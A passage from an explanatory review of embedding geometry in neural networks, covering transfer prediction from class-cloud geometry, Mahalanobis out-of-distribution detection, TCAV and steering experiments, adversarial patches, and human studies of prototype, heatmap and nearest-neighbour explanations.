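N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)),

where R is again a radius, though defined differently from the one above. D, the effective dimension, measures how many directions the classes vary in, with most weight on the points that limit where a border can go. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1. It is low when training has squeezed the clouds without making them easier to separate, and it approaches 0 if they shrink to points, as in neural collapse.

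The formula shows why forecasts about new classes are difficult. A low D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it is a warning sign for new ones.

Chou and colleagues trained several types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the random seed and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights). All the networks correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and between 88% and 95% of the test images. The researchers then froze the networks and trained new readouts for the categories of other collections, such as CIFAR-100. Networks that were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 could perform very differently on the new categories. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted these differences only weakly and inconsistently, whereas higher D and higher Ψ consistently went with better results.

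Chou and colleagues suspect that networks with low values have specialised too much. For instance, a network might recognise cows partly by the grass around them, which helps with typical photographs but not with a cow on a beach. They did not test whether their low-scoring networks relied on such shortcuts. Higher values predict better generalisation only among networks that are about equally good at the familiar task, since a network with random weights has a very high dimension but generalises poorly.

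### Ninety-two out of 126

Chou and colleagues ran a more practical test on 20 network designs from PyTorch, a widely used software library that offers two sets of trained weights for each design. The second set, v2, is more accurate on ImageNet than the first, v1. The researchers forecast that the set with clearly higher D and Ψ would do better on nine other image collections, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions. They made no forecast when the differences were within the measurement error.

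In MobileNetV3, for example, v1 has an effective dimension of 13.1 and a utility of 0.956, compared with 10.1 and 0.924 for v2. If the radius were 1 in both, N would be 13.7 for v1 and 10.9 for v2, so v2 separates ImageNet's categories more easily, and it is also slightly more accurate on them (75.3% compared with 74.0%). But new readouts trained on v1 did better on seven of the nine other collections, which matches the forecast from the rule.

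The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The table uses the published results for each design to compare it with two simpler rules: choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) and always choosing v1.

| Type of network | Comparisons | Higher D and Ψ | Higher ImageNet accuracy | Always v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99 | 80 | 26 | 73 |
| Vision transformer | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
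| All | 126 | 92 | 40 | 85 |

(One comparison between vision transformers was a tie. Chou and colleagues mention forecasts for 15 designs, but their results list 14, and 14 times nine is 126.)

The rule is correct 81% of the time on convolutional networks but only 44% on vision transformers. For the transformers, only the readout was fitted to ImageNet in the v1 weights, whereas the whole network was trained on it in v2. Three transformers are too few to tell whether the architecture or this difference in training caused the failures.

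Chou and colleagues compare their 73% with 37.22% for ImageNet accuracy, but the two figures cover different sets of comparisons. The 37.22% is 67 out of 180, which includes the designs for which the geometric rule gave no forecast. On the 126 comparisons where the rule gave a forecast, ImageNet accuracy was right in 40, or 32%. The geometric rule's advantage over ImageNet accuracy is therefore larger than the gap between the published figures.

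Always choosing v1 requires no geometry and gets 85 of the 126 comparisons right, only seven fewer than the geometric rule, because v1 usually transfers better. The geometric rule also chose v1 for 13 of the 14 designs. The difference comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50, where it chose v2 and was right on eight of nine collections, so its advantage rests on a single design. The nine comparisons for each design also involve the same two networks, so the 126 comparisons provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The CIFAR-10 experiments are stronger support for the markers because they used many networks trained under controlled conditions.

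Other geometric measures did about as well as D and Ψ. Used alone or in pairs, they gave correct predictions in 62% to 76% of cases, and some did slightly better. If overly compressed class clouds generally transfer badly, that would explain these results at least as well as anything specific to D and Ψ.

### Damaged pictures of familiar things

Geometry lost its advantage when Chou and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 categories but damaged the images, for example with noise, fog or pixelation. Ordinary test accuracy then predicted performance best, though it did not always work. This may be because damaged images require the same distinctions as the originals, while new categories can require distinctions that the network discarded during training.

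Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, report that geometry predicts accuracy on altered images. They saved a ResNet-18 at many stages of its training on CIFAR-10 and, at each stage, linked images of the same class that were among each other's nearest neighbours. They then calculated a score that rises with the number of ways to connect all the images of a class through these links without forming a loop. Stages with lower scores tended to have higher accuracy on shifted versions of CIFAR-10, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between score and accuracy.

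This is weak evidence against Chou and colleagues' finding. The average length of the embedding vectors, which requires no links between neighbours, did slightly better at −0.91. Many quantities change steadily during training while accuracy improves, so they will correlate with accuracy whether or not they have anything to do with robustness. When Hazratian and Zia used their measure to choose the best stage of training, they got the last one, which is the default choice. Using another of their measures, based on how much neighbourhoods overlap, they got a stage with 71% accuracy when the best stage had 90%. Chou and colleagues had a harder task because they compared finished networks that were about equally accurate.

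### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Unlike these methods, distances can be used on a single photograph, to decide whether the network should classify it at all. A network trained on cats, dogs and cars has to choose one of the three even for a giraffe, and its confidence may still be high. In the worked example, the readout would assign a 99.3% probability of being a cat to a point at (15, 10), which is far from every cat, because moving outwards increases the gap between the logits.

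Detectors for unfamiliar inputs instead check how far a point lies from the training examples. The most common distance for this is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the shape of the clouds. Suppose a class has its centroid at (2.5, 1.0), with standard deviations of 1.0 along the first coordinate and 0.2 along the second, and no correlation between them. A point at (4.0, 1.0) is 1.5 away in ordinary distance, and this is also 1.5 standard deviations. A point at (2.5, 2.0) is only 1.0 away, but that is 5 standard deviations, so it is much more unusual for the class. In general the squared distance of a point x from a centroid c is

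(x − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − c),

where Σ is a matrix that records how much the coordinates vary and correlate within a class. The standard method uses one Σ for all classes, calculates the distance to every centroid, and rejects the input if even the smallest distance is above a threshold.

The advantage of this distance over ordinary nearest neighbours is that it stays the same under any affine change of coordinates, such as stretching an axis, if the detector re-estimates Σ afterwards.

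An alternative is to measure the distance to the k-th nearest training example. This assumes nothing about the shape of the clouds, but it depends on how the axes are scaled. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a 2022 study showed that this simple method could match the best detectors of its time.

The Mahalanobis distance can work well on one network and badly on a similar one. Mueller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested it on NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside ImageNet's categories. With one vision transformer, the detector wrongly accepted 31.3% of the unfamiliar photographs. With a comparable model, it accepted 58.2%. (By convention, such tests set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images.)

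Mueller and Hein trace the problem to the assumption that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same Σ. In practice, the lengths of the embedding vectors vary in ways that this model doesn't allow, which distorts the distances. They therefore scaled every embedding to length 1 before measuring, which improved detection. This correction complicates interpretation, because stretching an axis now changes the result, as it does with cosine similarity.

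Researchers have proposed several other repairs. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes one that compares the distance to each class with the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the familiar data. An input then counts as unfamiliar only if it is far from the classes relative to how unusual it is overall. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the distances to all classes, not just the smallest. A familiar image is usually much closer to one class than to the rest, while an unfamiliar image's distances are more alike. For example, an image at distance 10 from the cats and 30 from both dogs and cars is probably a cat, but one at distances 10, 11 and 12 is more likely to be unfamiliar, even though its smallest distance is the same.

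*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) points out that outliers among the training images stretch the estimated cloud in their direction. A few unusual images can therefore cause a detector to measure some unfamiliar inputs as close to a class.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that CenterLoss, a training method that pulls each example towards its class centroid, makes detection worse, even though tighter classes would leave more empty space between them. One possible reason is that a network trained to ignore differences among cats may also ignore the differences between a cat and a fox. If both end up at the same point, no detector that uses only the embedding can tell them apart.

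## Moving the point: experiments that change the embedding

A probe can read a property that the network doesn't use. In earlier layers, the readout's weights give little help in checking this, because many nonlinear layers lie between the point and the label. The practical way to find out whether a direction matters there is to move the point along it and let the rest of the network run. (The random rotation of class clouds was a different sort of test, because it rearranged stored points after the network had finished.)

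### Three ways to move a point

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with only 30 images from a search engine.
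2. Record the activations at a chosen layer and train a probe to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and points at right angles to the probe's border, towards the striped side.
3. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra logit rises as the point starts to move along v. This slope is the dot product of v with the logit's gradient, the list of its slopes along each coordinate.
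4. Count the share of zebra photographs with a positive slope. This share is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5.

Suppose the layer has two coordinates, a for stripes and b for a horse-like shape, and the later layers compute the zebra logit as 3 × max(0, a + b − 2) − a. Increasing a by one unit raises the logit by 2 when a + b is above 2 and lowers it by 1 when a + b is below 2. If a + b is above 2 for eight of ten zebra photographs, the score for stripes is 0.8.

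In two widely used image classifiers, the method found that red matters for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are reassuring but unsurprising. Kim and colleagues also built a data set in which they knew roughly how much a concept mattered, and they report that the scores closely tracked its importance.

The score counts only the signs of the slopes, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a strong negative effect, although *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) interprets it that way. If eight slopes are 0.001 and two are −1, the score is 0.8 even though the average effect is negative. A score near 0.5 can come from two groups of photographs with large opposite effects. *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that counting only signs can also make the scores vary widely. The significance test doesn't measure the size of the effect either.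 With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2 between them, an average score of 0.53 would pass.

In the cat network from the worked example, a step along the "animal" direction (1, 1) raises the cat and dog logits equally. "Animal" therefore gets the highest possible TCAV score for "cat", although it doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. To test whether a concept does, a researcher would have to use the gap between the two logits instead of the cat logit alone.

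TCAV also uses a probe's weights as a step, although weights and steps are different kinds of vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) gives an example in which a concept shifts points along (1, 1), at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. A vector fitted to how the activations change with the concept matched (1, 1), but a vector fitted as a probe diverged from it. If the cat network's coordinates have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, the linear probe that best detects a shift along (1, 1) has the weights (1, 0). A step along (1, 0) widens the gap between cat and dog by 1, so the test would show an influence that the concept doesn't have.

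*Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept vectors can be entangled with other concepts and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which hints at entanglement.

Another design, activation replacement (often called activation patching), takes the new values from a second input. A researcher runs the network on a cat photograph and a dog photograph and stores the activations from the dog photograph. The researcher then runs the network on the cat photograph again, replaces some of the activations with the stored ones, and checks whether the label changes. Replacing a whole layer would be pointless, because the later layers would compute the same thing they did for the dog photograph.

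In the worked example, cat A is at (1.5, 1.0) and the dog is at (1.0, 2.0). Giving the cat the dog's position along (1, 1) moves it to (1.75, 1.25). The gap between the logits stays at 0.5, and the network still classifies it as "cat". Giving the cat the dog's position along (1, −1) instead moves it to (0.75, 1.75), and the classification changes to "dog". An advantage of replacement is that every inserted value comes from a real input, though the resulting mixture may not resemble any real input.

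In steering, a researcher adds the same vector to the activations for any input and compares the output with and without it, so no second input is needed. Random vectors of the same length serve as a control, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a network.

Steering can disagree with TCAV, which measures only how the logit changes at the start of the movement. A zebra photograph at (0.5, 1.0) has a logit of −0.5, and a slight increase in its stripe coordinate would lower the logit, so the photograph counts against stripes in TCAV. But adding 2 to the stripe coordinate moves the point past the bend in the function and raises the logit to 2.0.

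### Stretched borders

People tell two speech sounds apart more easily when a category border lies between them than when the sounds are equally different but belong to the same category. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) argues that efficient category learning has to produce a similar effect in a network, by stretching the space near the border and compressing it elsewhere. Noise does the most harm near the border, where a small disturbance can change the label.

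Let x be a scale from rounded to pointed ears, and p the probability that an animal at x is a cat. The categorical Fisher information measures how sensitive the category is to a small step along the scale. For two categories it is

p′² / (p(1 − p)),

where p′ is the slope of p. If p follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve with steepness s, then p′ = s·p(1 − p), and the information equals s²·p(1 − p). That is 0.25s² at the border, where p is 50%, and only 0.0099s² where p is 99%. According to the theory, the best training for a wide network with little noise makes the network's own sensitivity follow this quantity. With equal noise everywhere, distance grows with the square root of sensitivity. The same small difference in ears should therefore move the point about five times as far at the border as it does where the animal is almost certainly a cat.

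Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that stretching can be greatest slightly to one side of the border between two categories if one category varies more than the other. They checked the theory on artificial data and on the MNIST digits.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and recorded the activations of six models. The distance between the activations for 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance for other neighbouring numbers. There was no such jump at 15.

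The stretching near 10 may not come from learning the category. Only two of the models showed a clear boundary near 10 when Cacioli asked them to sort numbers by how many digits they had. The models also showed no stretching between cold and hot temperatures, which have different names but no matching change in how the numbers are written. Cacioli therefore attributes the stretching mainly to the change from one written digit to two. A stretched border can come from the format of the input, so finding one doesn't establish that a model uses the category.

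### A category the model barely uses

Cacioli tested this by steering one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A probe trained to separate numbers below 10 from the rest supplied the direction at each layer. The model had to say which of two numbers was larger, which it did almost perfectly, with a gap of about 8 between the logits of the two answers. Cacioli then added the category direction and measured how much the gap changed. (The paper calls this patching, but no activations from another input were involved.)

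| Layer | Change from category direction | Change from random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The category structure was clearest in the middle and later layers, where the push changed the gap by less than 1%. At layer 5 it changed the gap by about 8%, still far too little to reverse a typical answer. The push increased the gap at layer 5 and reduced it at layer 8, so the same category direction had opposite effects at different depths. Cacioli concludes that the layer with the most interpretable geometry is not the one that does the work. (Cacioli describes the fall from layer 5 to layer 16 as about 60-fold. The figures give 34-fold for layer 16 and 62-fold for layer 27.)

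The size of the push makes this conclusion less certain. Cacioli set its length by the length of the probe's weight vector, and a probe needs smaller weights when the groups are farther apart. If the two groups are 2 apart, the probe needs a weight vector about 0.5 long, and the push covers a quarter of the distance between them. If they are 10 apart, the vector is about 0.1 long and the push covers a hundredth of the distance. The layers where the categories are farthest apart may therefore have been pushed the least relative to that distance.

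Comparing the push with random pushes of the same length avoids part of this problem. By that measure, the category direction at layer 23 was 34 times as effective as a random one, not far below the 44 times at layer 8. The later layers may use the category a little, and a push as long as the distance between the two groups would be a better test. The experiment does show that clear structure in a layer is a poor guide to how much effect a given push there will have.

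### Predicting whether steering will work

Steering that works on average can still fail or backfire on individual inputs. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) looked for the reasons in the geometry of the training examples. (He is not the Braun who made a network draw elephants.) The thesis covers 36 behaviours and personality traits of Llama 2-7B-Chat, a language model from Meta.

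For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions with two answers, one that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. He ran the model on each question once with each answer attached and subtracted one set of activations from the other. He averaged the 250 differences to get the steering vector. He then added this vector to the activations for 500 new questions and measured how far the gap between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction.

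One predictor of success was how well the individual differences agreed with their average, measured by cosine similarity. An average can hide a lot of disagreement. Here are two invented sets of three differences:

| Differences | Average | Cosine similarities to the average | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.89, 0.89, 1 | 0.93 |
| (6, 0), (0, 3), (0, −3) | (2, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

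Both sets give the same steering vector, but in the second set it is unrelated to two of the three questions. Across the 36 behaviours, closer agreement was associated with larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

The other predictor was how well the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this with the discriminability index,

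d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two groups along that direction and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped groups, only about 2% of each group then lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% lies on the wrong side. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

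Researchers can calculate both measures from the training examples before steering anything, so the measures are real forecasts, unlike much of the geometric evidence on accuracy. They forecast which behaviours will be easy to steer, but not what will happen on a particular question. Braun suspects that steering fails when no straight direction approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That fits the circles found for days of the week, where no single step means "one day later". However, the correlations would look much the same if the model had no clear representation of some behaviours, or if the examples for them were poor. The evidence also comes from one fairly old model and questions with two fixed answers.

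Braun also made steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A steering vector that works is therefore not necessarily the one direction that represents the behaviour in the model.

### Turning a robot's wrist the wrong way

Researchers have also steered networks that process images. In 2025, Joseph and colleagues used features from a sparse autoencoder to steer CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies steering to MolmoBot, a network that moves a robot arm according to camera images and a written instruction. The researchers mapped how MolmoBot represents seven quantities, including the positions of the gripper and the target object. They then edited the activations for two of these quantities, the wrist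 angle and the gripper opening.

The wrist can turn 172.8 degrees either way from its middle position, so its two extremes are physically only about 14 degrees apart. But they lie far apart in the embedding, at the ends of an open arc. Because the arc curves, adding the same vector cannot produce a 20-degree turn from every starting position. The researchers therefore trained a small network to map the arc onto a circle, rotated the point there, and translated the change back into the original activations.

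The wrist turned the opposite way, by about a third of a degree in the next movement for each degree that a single edit added to the represented angle. When the researchers repeated the edit at every step, the wrist ended up rotated that way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited angle. The activations seem to record where the wrist is, and the rest of the network corrects the apparent error, much as a heating system switches off if someone warms the thermometer. MolmoBot clearly uses this geometry, but anyone who interpreted the arc as a command would have predicted the wrong movement.

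For the gripper, the researchers searched for vectors that would flip the command from open to closed, or the reverse, without affecting the arm's joints. The vectors flipped the command because the search selected them for it, so the informative result is their direction. Activations for open and closed grippers form two clouds, and each successful vector pointed from its own cloud towards the other. The direction that separates the clouds is therefore close to one that controls the gripper, although steering along the main direction alone also disturbed the arm.

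Another experiment changed the scene instead of the embedding. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching for an object, a probe began to classify the activations as "grasp", and the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. This fits with MolmoBot inferring the stage of the task from whether the arm is moving. It doesn't prove that the direction the probe reads causes the gripper to close, because freezing the arm could have caused both changes separately. The wrist and gripper edits tested more directly whether the network uses the directions that probes read, but they were made in the part of the network that chooses movements, so they provide little evidence about how its image layers recognise an object.

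### A baseball turns a whale into a shark

The most complete test in image recognition starts with a prediction about a picture. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) collected the activations that a million photographs produced in the image classifier InceptionV1. They projected these activations into two dimensions, divided the resulting map into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce similar activations and estimated which labels the average supported.

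Carter and colleagues then compared the parts of the atlas that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark". One picture on the shark side looked like the white teeth and pink inner mouth of a shark, but also like the red stitching on a baseball. Its activations supported several kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". They therefore guessed that pasting a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale would make the network label the photograph "great white shark".

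Adding a baseball to the whale photograph changed the model's answer to "shark", and enlarging the baseball changed it again, to "baseball". A calculation with invented numbers shows how both changes can happen. Suppose the original photograph has logits of 6 for whale, 5 for shark and 0 for baseball, and that each unit of the stitching feature adds 1 to shark and 2 to baseball.

| Strength of stitching | Whale | Shark | Baseball | Answer |
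|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | whale |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | shark |
| 6 | 6 | 11 | 12 | baseball |

Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. One patch, of noodles, was meant to change the label from "frying pan" to "wok". Another, which resembled part of a steam locomotive, was meant to change "snorkeller" to "scuba diver", apparently because the network used locomotive features to detect air tanks. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five photographs, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. The researchers also compared each patch with random noise, to check that it did more than cover up evidence for the original label.

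This is a strong case for the geometric account, because people read a possible mistake off the layout and then produced it by visibly changing the picture. It also follows the advice to use flattened plots to suggest hypotheses and to test them elsewhere. However, a success rate of two in five leaves much unexplained. Carter and colleagues tested only one network and caution that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch.

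In adversarial images, by contrast, people usually can't see what has changed. To make one, someone calculates for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would favour a wrong label, then shifts each value slightly in that direction. Suppose that shifting one of the 150,528 values in an AlexNet image by a single brightness level, out of 256, changes the gap between the right and the wrong logit by only 0.0001. If every shift favours the wrong label, the gap changes by 15, enough to overturn even a confident answer. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.04. (Real networks aren't linear, but over such small changes they can be close enough for the method to work.)

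Two pictures can therefore look the same to people and have almost identical pixels, yet lie on opposite sides of a border in the embedding. Adding a baseball to the whale picture is a visible change, and it moves the picture to the shark side even though the whale itself is the same. Nearness in the embedding reflects what the network has computed from the pixels, so the objects themselves can be more or less alike than their points suggest. If an adversarial photograph of a cat ends up among the ostriches, a list of its nearest neighbours would correctly contain ostriches, even though people would see no ostrich in the photograph.

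## Do people predict a model better when shown its neighbours, prototypes or concepts?

Someone who sees the adversarial cat surrounded by ostriches in the embedding would probably notice that the label "ostrich" is wrong, but they could have rejected the label without seeing the ostriches because they know what cats look like. Catching an error also differs from predicting what the network will answer for the next photograph. People's feeling that they understand the network may not match their ability to do either. Studies with human participants often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

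### From coordinates to something people can read

The simplest way to explain an image's embedding is to show the training images whose embeddings are closest to it. These neighbours are easy to look at, but people have to guess which resemblance matters. Some training images, called hubs, can also appear among the neighbours of hundreds of unrelated images.

Prototype networks try to remove the guesswork by comparing parts of pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in three steps:

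1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of points, one for each patch of the picture.
2. For each learned prototype, which is a point in the same space, the network finds the closest patch. It converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. A readout turns the scores into logits.

Each species has ten prototypes. Training moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species, so people can view it as part of a real picture.

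A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for similarity to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, the squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and any other species. With those weights, the two prototypes together add 3.2 to the logit for clay-coloured sparrow and subtract 0.5 from the logit for Brewer's sparrow. The explanation "this head looks like that head" therefore describes the actual calculation, as the distance between two faces does in FaceNet.

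A third translation is a list of named concepts with their contributions to a logit, such as "whiskers +2.0, pointed ears +1.5, grass −0.3". The usual alternative to all three is a heatmap, which shows which regions of a picture influenced the answer but not what the network detected there.

### Learning to predict the network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) directly tests whether explanations teach people how a network behaves. Participants study five images with the network's answers, and some participants also see an explanation of each answer. They then predict the network's answers to seven new images, without explanations. After three such rounds, the researchers divide the accuracy of the group who saw explanations by that of the group who saw none. If the groups get 75% and 60% right, the explanations have a utility of 1.25.

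Hiding the explanations during the test matters because an explanation can give the answer away. A heatmap that encoded the label would let people score 100% without learning anything about the network. If the network is usually right, people can also score well by naming the object correctly. In two of their three tasks, Colin and colleagues therefore used a set of images, half of which the network had misclassified.

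They recruited 1,150 people and tested six kinds of heatmap. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap | Utility of best heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a network that relies on the background | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 85% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% | 1.00 |

Heatmaps helped a great deal when the network relied on a particular place in the picture, such as the snow behind a husky. They didn't help with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if the network relies on their shape. In support of this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The standard automatic measure of how faithfully a heatmap reflects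 the network did not predict whether the heatmap would help people.

Prototypes and concepts are meant to show what a model recognises, which heatmaps leave out. Colin and colleagues tested only heatmaps, though they say their procedure would also work for concept explanations. They also cite an experiment with synthetic images in which people had to find the features that biased a network. People did no better with concept explanations or altered versions of the images than with no explanation.

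The closest test of prototypes used a simulated racing car. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people, one of which saw typical situations that the driving program treated as similar to the current one. This group better anticipated when the program would fail. The result is encouraging, but it involves a small number of driving actions, not object recognition.

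*EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to already-trained image classifiers. Participants saw a photograph with explanations for the network's two highest-scoring classes, and did better than chance at picking the one the network had chosen. Since the explanations were in view, people may have compared the two sets of prototypes without learning anything they could apply to another photograph.

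Nobody seems to have published the decisive experiment on the sparse-autoencoder features of image models, in which people study the features and then, without seeing them, predict how the model will label new photographs. Some researchers use a language model in place of human participants, as *ConSim* (2025) does to evaluate concept explanations. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanations, so its correct predictions may not show that the explanations were useful.

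### Catching errors with nearest neighbours

More is known about whether neighbours help people catch a model's mistakes. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs, each with the network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people saw only this, while others also saw either a heatmap or the three training images closest to the photograph in the network's last convolutional layer.

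All three neighbours came from the class the network predicted. In the worked example, the cat's nearest neighbour is a dog, but this method would show three cats. People therefore could not see any neighbours from rival classes.

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (Grad-CAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
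| Heatmap (extremal perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object, ignoring the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, which contains mostly familiar things, neighbours did best, beating no explanation by 3.6 points. With about 32 people in each group, that lead is roughly two standard errors, so it could still be luck. Everyone saw three random examples of the predicted class before each question. If the lead is real, the neighbours must have helped by being near the photograph in embedding space, or by being on the screen during the question, and not just by showing people what the class looks like.

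The result was reversed on dog breeds, partly because of the mix of pictures. A third were adversarial and another third were ordinary mistakes, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Every group did worse than that on dogs. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often they occur, people shown neighbours got 82.9% right on dogs, better than any other group and better than a computer that accepted every label above a fixed confidence (81.1%).

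Neighbours therefore helped people with ordinary dog pictures but hurt their performance on adversarial ones. In the adversarial pictures, the network often mistook one breed for a near-identical one. An explanation by example relies on the viewer to see the mismatch, and people who couldn't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter took three photographs of the wrong breed as confirmation.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, studied this problem using digits from the Kannada script, which their 98 participants were unlikely to know. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, while the other saw examples chosen because they resembled a typical member of the predicted class in the regions that most influenced the network. On average, these examples were farther from the digit being classified than the ordinary neighbours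 were (6.9 against 4.9) but closer to the class prototype (4.1 against 5.6).

People rated how correct the network's answers were on a five-point scale. Those shown ordinary neighbours gave its mistakes 2.83, and those shown typical class members gave them 2.49. Both groups rated correct answers about 4.3. A misclassified digit usually lies near other odd members of the wrong class, which make the mistake look reasonable, while a typical member makes it easier to spot. So the examples that best describe a point's position are not the ones that best help people judge the answer. Because every group saw explanations, the experiment can't establish whether ordinary neighbours were better than no explanation.

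### Patches that look alike only to the network

Another weakness of ProtoPNet explanations is that they depend on people seeing the likeness the network has measured. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the network can rate image patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look alike.

One experiment started with a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head with a prototype of a head, then changed the pixels by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, too little for people to notice. The network still named the right species, but its explanation now matched the bird's stomach with the head prototype, often with a very high score.

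In the other experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as could happen if the pictures came from different sources. When they gave the trained network an uncompressed photograph of one of these species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions look almost the same. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression. It did use the distances behind these scores, but the explanation showed only a patch of bird, which didn't reveal that the distances reflected compression. Training on perturbed images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

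These were demonstrations on selected pictures. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021; not the Kim who developed TCAV) tested the question with people in *HIVE*, running 19 studies with 50 participants each. For ProtoTree, which uses prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree, people's ratings of the similarity between two patches had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores. There was no significant relation for ProtoPNet either, but the ProtoPNet result is weak evidence because the published p-values imply that each correlation used only ten values.

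Kim and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people judge answers. People who saw one ProtoPNet answer at a time believed 73% of the correct ones and 54% of the incorrect ones. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they believed 72% and 67%. In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible species, without names, and had to pick the right one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the network's answer was right, people succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM. In this task, prototypes helped people somewhat, but less than the heatmaps they were meant to improve on.

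Difficulty understanding decision trees probably doesn't explain ProtoTree's poor result, because people answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly. The comparison may still be unfair to prototypes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so people couldn't follow the network's actual reasoning. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the full ones overwhelming, which is also a problem for the method. A single ProtoPNet answer comes with ten prototypes, ten heatmaps and twenty numbers.

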